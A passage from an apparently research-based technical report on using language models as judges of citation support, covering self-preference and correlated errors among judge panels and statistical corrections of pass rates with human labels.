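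In the experiment, models answered 8,707 difficult questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The multiple-choice answers gave each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

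This correlation could arise without bias, since better models may both resemble capable judges and deserve higher scores. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure whether scores still rise with similarity after accounting for accuracy. The partial correlations were positive for all nine judges, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. A regression that included both similarity and accuracy also found a separate effect of each. Similarity mattered most for the smaller judges.

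The control is imperfect because multiple-choice accuracy does not fully measure the quality of free-text answers. The judges could also rely only on their own knowledge, as in Kim and colleagues' study of correlated errors, so the effect should be weaker for a citation judge that reads the passage.

In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for shared failures among 18 models from six families, giving more weight to questions that most other models got right. They found links within families and between companies, including among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On questions from other subjects, a judge's approvals tended to be less reliable when the graded model shared more of the judge's failures (a correlation of 0.51).

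However, that result may partly reflect the quality of the graded models. Kuai and colleagues measure reliability as the share of approved answers that are correct. This share is lower for a weak model even if the judge has the same error rates for every model.

### What a majority vote can correct

A panel of judges can outvote a member that favours its own model or misreads a passage. Suppose each of three judges is wrong on 10% of pairs. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. The majority is therefore wrong on 2.8% of pairs. If all three judges err on the same pairs, the vote corrects nothing:

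| Overlap between the judges' errors | Majority error |
|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 2.8% |
| Half of each judge's errors shared by all three, the rest independent | 5.8% |
| Complete | 10% |

Judges from different companies help if they make different mistakes. Adding a judge that is closely related to one already on the panel can make the panel worse. Suppose one judge is wrong on 5% of pairs, and the other two are closely related models that are wrong on the same 15%. The two related judges always agree, so they decide every majority vote, and the panel is also wrong on 15% of pairs, three times as often as the accurate judge alone.

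Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap on a task close to citation checking. Nine judges from seven families read a short text and a statement, then decided whether the text implied the statement, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. A third test asked which of two explanations fitted a story. Each test had 1,000 items:

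| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Panel, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Implication, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choice of explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes, with a formula from survey statistics. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ:

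effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the first set, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, three judges would count as 1.7 votes and five as 1.95, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the nine judges' total to 1.9 votes.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average correlation was 0.44 for pairs of judges from the same family and 0.39 for other pairs. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. All nine judges agreed on 319 items in the first set, but they were wrong on 9.1% of them.

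These figures may overstate the problem for ordinary citations because the items were unusually ambiguous. In the first set, at least 80% of people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items, so many of the shared "errors" were answers that a large minority of people also gave. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 clearer items.

The best single judge also has an advantage in this comparison, since Kohli needed human labels to identify it. Without labels, a panel protects a developer from picking the worst judge. Verga and colleagues (2024), who proposed panels of smaller models, reported results more favourable to panels. Kohli gives as one reason that they compared panels with the average judge.

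### Less bias, but little gain in accuracy

Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five judges, each from a different family. For code, they compared each judge's ratio on its own output with the panel's ratio on the same output:

| Author of the code | Ratio when judging itself | Ratio when the panel judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
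| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The panel removed most of the excess false passes for GPT-5, but it was still about four times as likely to pass a failure by GPT-5 as one by an unrelated model. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so at least two other judges must have made the same mistake each time. Shared errors or subtle bugs could explain this better than favouritism.

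On instruction following, the panel was at least as accurate as each of its members. GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10, but chance could explain the change for any single judge.

Pombal and colleagues conclude that a panel reduces self-preference mainly by including accurate judges, and to a lesser extent by including judges from different families. Their regression does not support this, because it predicts the average self-preference of the panel's members instead of the panel's own, and that average rises with the members' accuracy.

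In Koyama and colleagues' results for image captions, a panel also affected bias more than accuracy. The panel combined five judges, with weights fitted to human ratings, and reduced the self-preference score for GPT-4o's captions from 1.08 to 0.23, where 0 means no preference. Its scores correlated with human ratings slightly more strongly than GPT-4o's did on one test set (0.564 against 0.561) and less strongly on another (0.590 against 0.615). The researchers chose this combination because it had the least bias, so the reduction might be smaller on new captions.

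Weighting the votes can help when some judges are much better than others. With three judges, Kuai and colleagues raised accuracy from 84.7% to 88.2% by giving more weight to accurate judges and less to those that shared failures with each other or with the graded model. Weighting by accuracy alone reached 88.1%, so the adjustment for shared failures added almost nothing.

### Two kinds of judge, wrong in the same places

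A developer could instead combine different kinds of judges. Decision models write no reasoning, so they might make different mistakes from ordinary language models. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch compared the decision model Jev with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on about 5,000 human-labelled judgments of essays, conversations and other texts.

On Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven test sets, the other three judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). If the judges' errors were independent, the figure would have been about 50%, given how often each judge made the same kind of mistake elsewhere. More expensive models from the same companies repeated 94.8% of the errors. The three original judges also repeated 86.5% of Decider's most confident errors, compared with the 47.9% expected if errors were independent.

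Some of these errors may reflect doubtful labels. On the test sets with several human raters per item, the raters had disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Most of the tests also used rating scales, and all the judges may have been stricter than people on those scales. But there was a smaller excess of the same kind among Decider's errors on yes-or-no medical criteria, where 44% were repeated, compared with an expected 25%.

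Shared errors also limit what a system can gain by sending doubtful cases to a second judge. Starting with Jev and passing its uncertain verdicts to one of the three language models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the threshold was chosen in hindsight. Do Rosario and Atef's combination of Jev and GPT-6 Astra, which checked claims against sources, gained almost nothing. Such combinations are therefore useful mainly for saving money.

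### Several judges in grounding benchmarks

The FACTS Grounding benchmark uses judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Jacovi and colleagues call multiple judges essential when the judges' models are in the ranking. They average the three judges' scores instead of taking a majority vote on each answer. As a check, they combined each judge's separate rankings on the public and private halves of the benchmark and got the same final order.

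These judges gave their own models an estimated bonus of about two points, as described in the previous section. In a three-judge average, this bonus adds only about 0.7 points. It largely cancels out when comparing models from companies that each have a judge on the panel, but a model from a fourth company gets no bonus.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark with improved judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). A judge's bias of less than a point toward one model could change the order of the last three, whose margins of error are about two points each.

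*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports that a majority vote of three judges can be more accurate than one judge, but that o3-mini alone did better on one set of questions. The leaderboard uses a single judge to save money.

When a second judge is used to check a result, the comparison must also include that result. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of an assistant that answers students' questions about policies, GPT-5.4 ranked itself first of seven models. The researchers added Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B as judges, and the three rankings had correlations of 0.89 to 0.96. But these correlations leave out each judge's own model, so they don't show whether GPT-5.4 deserved first place. The researchers could neither confirm nor rule out self-preference.

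### Choosing a judge when none is fully independent

Labelled pairs from the system under test are still the best guide, because an accurate relative can be a better judge than an inaccurate outsider. When candidates have similar error rates, or when there are no labels yet, the evidence favours this order:

1. A capable judge from another company, with no known training link to the answering model and no role in the system that writes the answers.
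2. If every good candidate is related to one of the models in a comparison, three judges from different companies, with their scores averaged and also reported separately. More judges add cost but little independent information.
3. An older or more distant relative of the answering model, if it is accurate enough. The support for this is indirect, because Li and colleagues tested relatives of a model's teacher, not relatives of the model itself.
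4. A close sibling of the answering model, its teacher or its student. No study compares these directly on citations.
5. The answering model itself, mainly for comparing versions of the same system.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to write and judge all the answers. It compared only configurations of its own system, so a general preference for GPT-5.1's writing would not favour one configuration over another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also regraded the answers to 50 questions, and the two judges agreed moderately. This design can show which configuration is better, but the pass rate may still be too high. The comparison can also be wrong if one configuration produces more of the errors that GPT-5.1 cannot detect in its own work.

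## Correcting a judge's scores with human labels

Even a carefully chosen judge makes errors that affect its pass rate. If people grade a few hundred of the same pairs, a developer can use their labels to measure how large the errors are and correct the rate with simple arithmetic. The developer can also use the labels to set the score below which a tool sends a citation to a person.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

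The developer should draw a random sample of pairs from each answering model, because a judge may make different errors on different models. Graders should not see the judge's verdicts, since people in the TREC contest agreed with GPT-4o more often when they could see its grade. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) also hid which model had written each answer when experts checked its judge's grades.

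Two people should grade at least part of the sample independently. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, a judge and an expert agreed with a kappa of only 0.52. Two experts agreed little better, with a kappa of 0.54 on the 100 of 320 responses that the second expert labelled without seeing the other labels. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the categories rather than the judge.

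Once two graders agree well on the same claims, they can split the remaining claims between them. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people graded the same 49 claims, agreed on 87.8% of them, and then labelled separate claims. This saves time, but there is no second grader to catch mistakes in the later labels.

If 95% of a system's citations are good, a random sample of 200 labeled citations will include about ten bad ones. If the judge accepts three of those ten, its measured false pass rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 60%.

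Labelling extra pairs that the judge flagged will turn up more bad citations, but the counts then need weights. The judge in an earlier example passed 865 of 1,000 citations and flagged 135. Suppose people label 100 from each group:

| Judge's verdict | Labelled good | Labelled bad | Citations each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 99 | 1 | 8.65 |
| Flag | 70 | 30 | 1.35 |

The raw counts give a false pass rate of 1 in 31, or 3%, and a false fail rate of 70 in 169, or 41%. Weighting each labelled citation by the number of citations it represents gives 18% and 10%, close to the true rates of 20% and 10%. The false pass rate still depends on a single bad citation among the passes, so measuring it well requires labelling more passes.

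Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends collecting more human ratings where the judge predicts them poorly. In this example, those are the flagged citations, because most of the citations the judge flags are good. To estimate the overall pass rate from 200 labels, the best split is about 120 passed and 80 flagged citations, instead of the 173 and 27 expected in a random sample. The estimate would be as precise as one from 400 random labels without a judge. This reduces the labels needed by half, compared with 20% when the same judge is used with a random sample. The limit that Dorner and colleagues proved does not apply here, because it assumes that the citations people label are chosen at random.

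*Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues) tested seven ways of choosing cases for people to label. The resulting estimates of how well a judge agrees with people were up to 41% more precise than those from random samples.

### How fixed error rates distort comparisons

Suppose a judge passes 90% of supported citations and 40% of unsupported ones, whichever model wrote them. It grades 100 citations from each of two systems:

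| | Good citations | Good and passed | Bad and passed | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 81 | 4 | 85% |
| System B | 60 | 54 | 16 | 70% |

The true gap between the two systems is 30 percentage points, but the gap in the judge's scores is only 15. The judge underrates the better system because more of that system's citations are good and can be wrongly rejected. It overrates the worse system because more of that system's citations are bad and can be wrongly accepted. This judge's pass rate is correct only when 80% of a system's citations are good, because the two kinds of error then cancel.

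To reverse the distortion, write t for the true share of good citations, r for the judge's pass rate, f for its false fail rate and p for its false pass rate. The judge passes a share 1 − f of the good citations and a share p of the bad ones:

r = t(1 − f) + (1 − t)p = p + t(1 − f − p)

Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (r − p) / (1 − f − p)

For system A, this is (0.85 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.40), or 0.90. For system B, it is (0.70 − 0.40) / 0.50, or 0.60. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

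Lee and colleagues also give a way to divide the labels between supported and unsupported cases. People first label about ten of each, and a formula uses the error rates from this pilot to divide the rest. For system A, the formula assigns about 52 of 200 labels to unsupported citations, compared with 20 in a random sample. But the formula assumes low error rates, and this judge's are high, so minimising the variance directly gives about 31 instead.

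Those extra unsupported cases should not come only from pairs the judge flagged, or the measured false pass rate will be zero by construction. The developer can use weights, as above, or keep labelling random pairs until enough unsupported ones turn up.

### When the error-rate correction fails

The correction divides by 1 − f − p, a quantity known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad citations equally often. An error of one percentage point in the pass rate becomes two points after the correction if J is 0.5, and ten points if J is 0.1.

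Correcting a pass rate with error rates measured on a different kind of citation can give an impossible result. For example, GPT-4o passed 93% of the research agents' citations that Goo and colleagues sampled, and correcting that figure with its error rates on SciFact would give about 224%. A developer can tell from an impossible result that the error rates do not apply, but not from a wrong result that is plausible.

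When labels are scarce, it is easy to assume that a judge's error rates are the same across all the items it grades. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs to correct a judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of points from different reviewers. None of the labelled pairs came from two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for such pairs. They call this assumption plausible but untested.

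Comparisons between answering models are most likely to be wrong when the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose two systems each have 80% good citations, and the judge passes 90% of the good ones from both. It passes 40% of the first system's bad citations but 60% of the second's, perhaps because the second system's errors are subtler or the judge is biased towards its own model. The raw pass rates are 80% and 84%. If the developer measures the judge's error rates only on the first system and applies them to both, the corrected rates are 80% and 88%, so the correction widens the second system's false lead from 4 points to 8.

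Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case in answers to biology exam questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points:

| | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
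| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Weighted prediction-powered estimate | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The correction with shared error rates gave the wrong model a large lead, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. With separate error rates for each model, the intervals were more than 95 points wide because J was only 0.09 to 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers, compared with 0.38 to 0.53 for Qwen 2.5's. The prediction-powered method, described next, identified the better model but greatly overestimated its lead.

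In mathematics, J was higher and differed between the two models by an amount small enough to be chance. But the shared correction still gave Qwen 2.5 a lead of 5.7 to 8.9 points, although the models were almost tied. Fiedler therefore treats similar values of J as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates safely.

### The prediction-powered estimate

Prediction-powered inference corrects the pass rate without estimating the two error rates. In its plain version, the judge grades a large set of pairs, people and the judge both grade a small random sample, and the difference between them on that sample corrects the large set:

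estimate = judge's pass rate on the large set + (people's pass rate − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge passes 84% of 5,000 pairs. People label another 200 from the same system:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: supported | 168 | 14 | 182 |
| People: not supported | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

People pass 91% of the sample and the judge passes 86%, so the estimate is 84% + 5%, or 89%.

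The 200 labels alone give an estimate of 91%, so the judge is useful only if it makes that estimate more precise. With a pass scored as 1 and a fail as 0, the human label minus the judge's verdict is +1 for the 14 false fails, −1 for the 4 false passes and 0 for the rest. These differences have a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 18/200 − 0.05², or 0.0875. The labels have a variance of 0.91 × 0.09, or 0.0819. The plain version of the correction is therefore slightly less precise than the labels alone, even before counting the uncertainty from the 5,000 pairs.

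The plain version gives the judge's verdicts too much weight. In the sample, people passed 168 of the 172 citations that the judge passed (97.7%) and 14 of the 28 that it failed (50%). A pass instead of a fail therefore raises the chance that a citation is good by 47.7 percentage points, but the plain version treats it as worth 100. The weighted version multiplies the judge's contribution by λ:

estimate = people's pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the large set − judge's pass rate on the sample)

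A λ of 1 gives the plain version, and a λ of 0 uses the labels alone. The best value here is 0.477 / (1 + 200/5,000), or 0.458, where the division accounts for the limited size of the large set. The estimate is 0.91 + 0.458 × (0.84 − 0.86), or about 90%. Its variance is 0.000278, compared with 0.000410 for the labels alone, so it is about as precise as an estimate from 300 labels alone.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a simpler method that gives almost the same answer. The judge passed 84% of the 5,000 pairs and failed 16%. About 97.7% of the passed pairs and about half of the failed pairs should be good, so the overall share of good pairs is 0.84 × 0.977 + 0.16 × 0.5, or about 90%.

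These are the results of each method on the same data, with approximate 95% margins:

| Method | Estimate | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 84% | ±1.0 |
| Human labels alone | 91% | ±4.0 |
| Error-rate correction | 88% | ±6.0 |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 89% | ±4.2 |
| Prediction-powered, weighted | 90% | ±3.3 |

The judge alone has the narrowest margin because that margin ignores the judge's errors. The error-rate correction has the widest because it divides by J, here 0.70, which magnifies the uncertainty in the judge's pass rate and both error rates. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large random samples, even the plain prediction-powered estimate is more precise than the error-rate correction. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human choices between chatbot answers, and the error-rate correction did no better with any of them than using the same number of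 labels directly.

The prediction-powered estimate also works with partial support, because it accepts numerical grades. On the TREC pairs that people graded from scratch, with partial support worth 0.5, people's grades averaged 0.53 and GPT-4o's averaged 0.64. The plain version of the estimate would therefore subtract the difference, 0.11, from GPT-4o's average on new pairs of the same kind.

### Old labels and small samples

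The error-rate correction has an advantage when the labels are old. Suppose people labelled system A's citations when 90% were good and the judge passed 85%. After a change to the system's search component, only 60% are good and the judge passes 70%. If the judge's error rates have not changed, the error-rate correction gives the right answer, 60%. The plain prediction-powered estimate adds the old five-point difference to the new 70% and gives 75%.

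This is why Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction, while Chen and colleagues favour prediction-powered methods for their precision. The weighted prediction-powered estimate is the better choice when there are new human labels for a random sample of citations from every answering model. The error-rate correction is useful when only older labels are available, provided the new citations are about as hard to judge as the old ones.

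A third method may help when there are very few labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the pass rate and both error rates together, but keeps the error rates within ranges that the labels make plausible. This can add a small bias while reducing random variation. The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when it used separate error rates for groups of cases with similar judge confidence.

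### Flagging bad citations with a conformal threshold

An accurate pass rate doesn't identify which citations are bad, so a tool can flag every citation the judge scores at or below a cut-off. Conformal prediction uses labeled examples to set that cut-off so that, on average, the tool catches a chosen share of the bad citations.

Goo and colleagues start with citations that people have labelled as unsupported and sort their scores from lowest to highest. With n such citations and a target catch rate of c, the cut-off is the score in position k:

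k = (n + 1) × c, rounded up

With 99 unsupported citations and a target of 90%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th lowest score. If a new unsupported citation resembles these 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all 100 scores are ranked. In 90 of those positions, its score is no higher than the cut-off, so the tool flags it.

The extra 1 in the formula matters for small samples. With 25 known bad citations, Goo and colleagues caught 85% with the simple 90th percentile and 92% with the conformal rule. With 200, the two methods were nearly equal. The formula needs at least nine known bad citations for a target of 90%, and at least 19 for a target of 95%. With fewer, it gives a position beyond the end of the list.

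The guarantee holds on average over many possible samples. With 99 labelled cases, the catch rate for a particular cut-off will usually be within about six points of 90%. The guarantee also places no limit on false flags, so a poor judge can meet the target by flagging many good citations, which people will then have to review.

### When new citations are harder

The guarantee depends on new bad citations resembling the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues first set the cut-off using passages that came from the right research paper but did not answer the question. These were easy to spot, and the 90% cut-off flagged only about 3% of OpenScholar's citations and 6% of PaperQA2's.

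Goo and colleagues then applied the same cut-off to SciFact's 71 unsupported claims, which have on-topic passages, and caught only 37% of them. Cut-offs with targets of 94% and 98% caught 44% and 61%. Catching 90% required raising the cut-off from 0.42 to 0.83, which would flag about 46% of the agents' citations. The SciFact cases were deliberately hard, and they expect real errors to fall between the two sets in difficulty.

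Other studies also found that these methods can miss their targets when the new data differ from the labelled data. The method in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) selects passages that support a claim and passages that refute it. On a different dataset, it missed its targets by up to 12.7 percentage points, though recalibrating by group greatly reduced the gap for supporting passages. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that a filter for false claims could miss its target when the labelled claims came from GPT-4 and the new ones from the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

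Goo and colleagues recommend labelling at least 200 flagged citations from the system that will use the tool. But if people label only citations flagged at the current cut-off, every labelled score will be at or below that cut-off, so the new one can never be higher. The sample would also miss the bad citations that the tool passed, so it has to include passed citations too. If 10% of citations are bad, finding 99 bad ones by random sampling takes about 990 labels, so guaranteeing a high catch rate can take far more labels than estimating the pass rate.

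### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the check and see how much the judge's errors could have changed the result. Goo and colleagues ask researchers to name the verifier and protocol, while Fiedler also asks for the correction method, the source of the labels and the judge's error rates. For the worked example, a report could state:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge | exact model version and date, settings, full prompt, and how much of each source it read |
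| Passing grade | full support only |
| Human labels | 200 random pairs from this answering model, two graders, judge's verdicts hidden |
| False fails | 14 of 182, or 8% (interval 5% to 12%) |
| False passes | 4 of 18, or 22% (interval 9% to 45%) |
| Judge's pass rate | 84% of 5,000 pairs |
| Corrected pass rate | 90% (interval 87% to 93%), weighted prediction-powered estimate |

Comparing two models also requires each model's error rates and an interval for the difference between their scores. If J is low or differs clearly between the models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the correction that gives the most attractive result.

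### When to relabel and when to use people

Each new version of a judge needs a new check against human labels. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes five updates to models that scored essays. All five changed how strict the judge was, and some made it stricter while others made it more lenient. A provider can change a model without changing its name, so a developer should use a dated version where one exists.

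When a judge model is updated, subtracting the average change in its scores may not correct them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared successive versions of judges that scored research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and recalibration brought its decisions closer to the older model's. But Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which recalibration cannot fix. Zhang and Yang propose running about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of known cases to decide whether to recalibrate the new judge, reject it or rescore everything.

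These checks need no new human labels, because the new judge can grade pairs that people have already labelled. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses such a set to monitor a judge continuously. The labelled cases never change, so any shift in the judge's scores on them must come from the judge, not the system it grades. The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. A common alternative is to repeat an ordinary significance test after every new case. This raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, because each repetition is another chance to be wrong.

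A fixed set of human labels cannot show that new citations have become harder to judge. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that an unchanged judge can agree less with people when users, policies or the mix of cases change. A developer therefore needs fresh labels after changing the answering model or its search component, or when users start asking different kinds of questions. Labeling a small random sample at regular intervals can catch unannounced changes.

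People should review flagged citations before a tool deletes them, and Goo and colleagues say their tool should not be the only safeguard where safety is at stake. If the cut-off needed for a safe catch rate flags nearly half of the citations, as it did on the hard SciFact cases, a better judge or full human review may make more sense. Reviewers should also check some of the citations that the judge passed, because checking only the flagged ones would miss any it passed wrongly.
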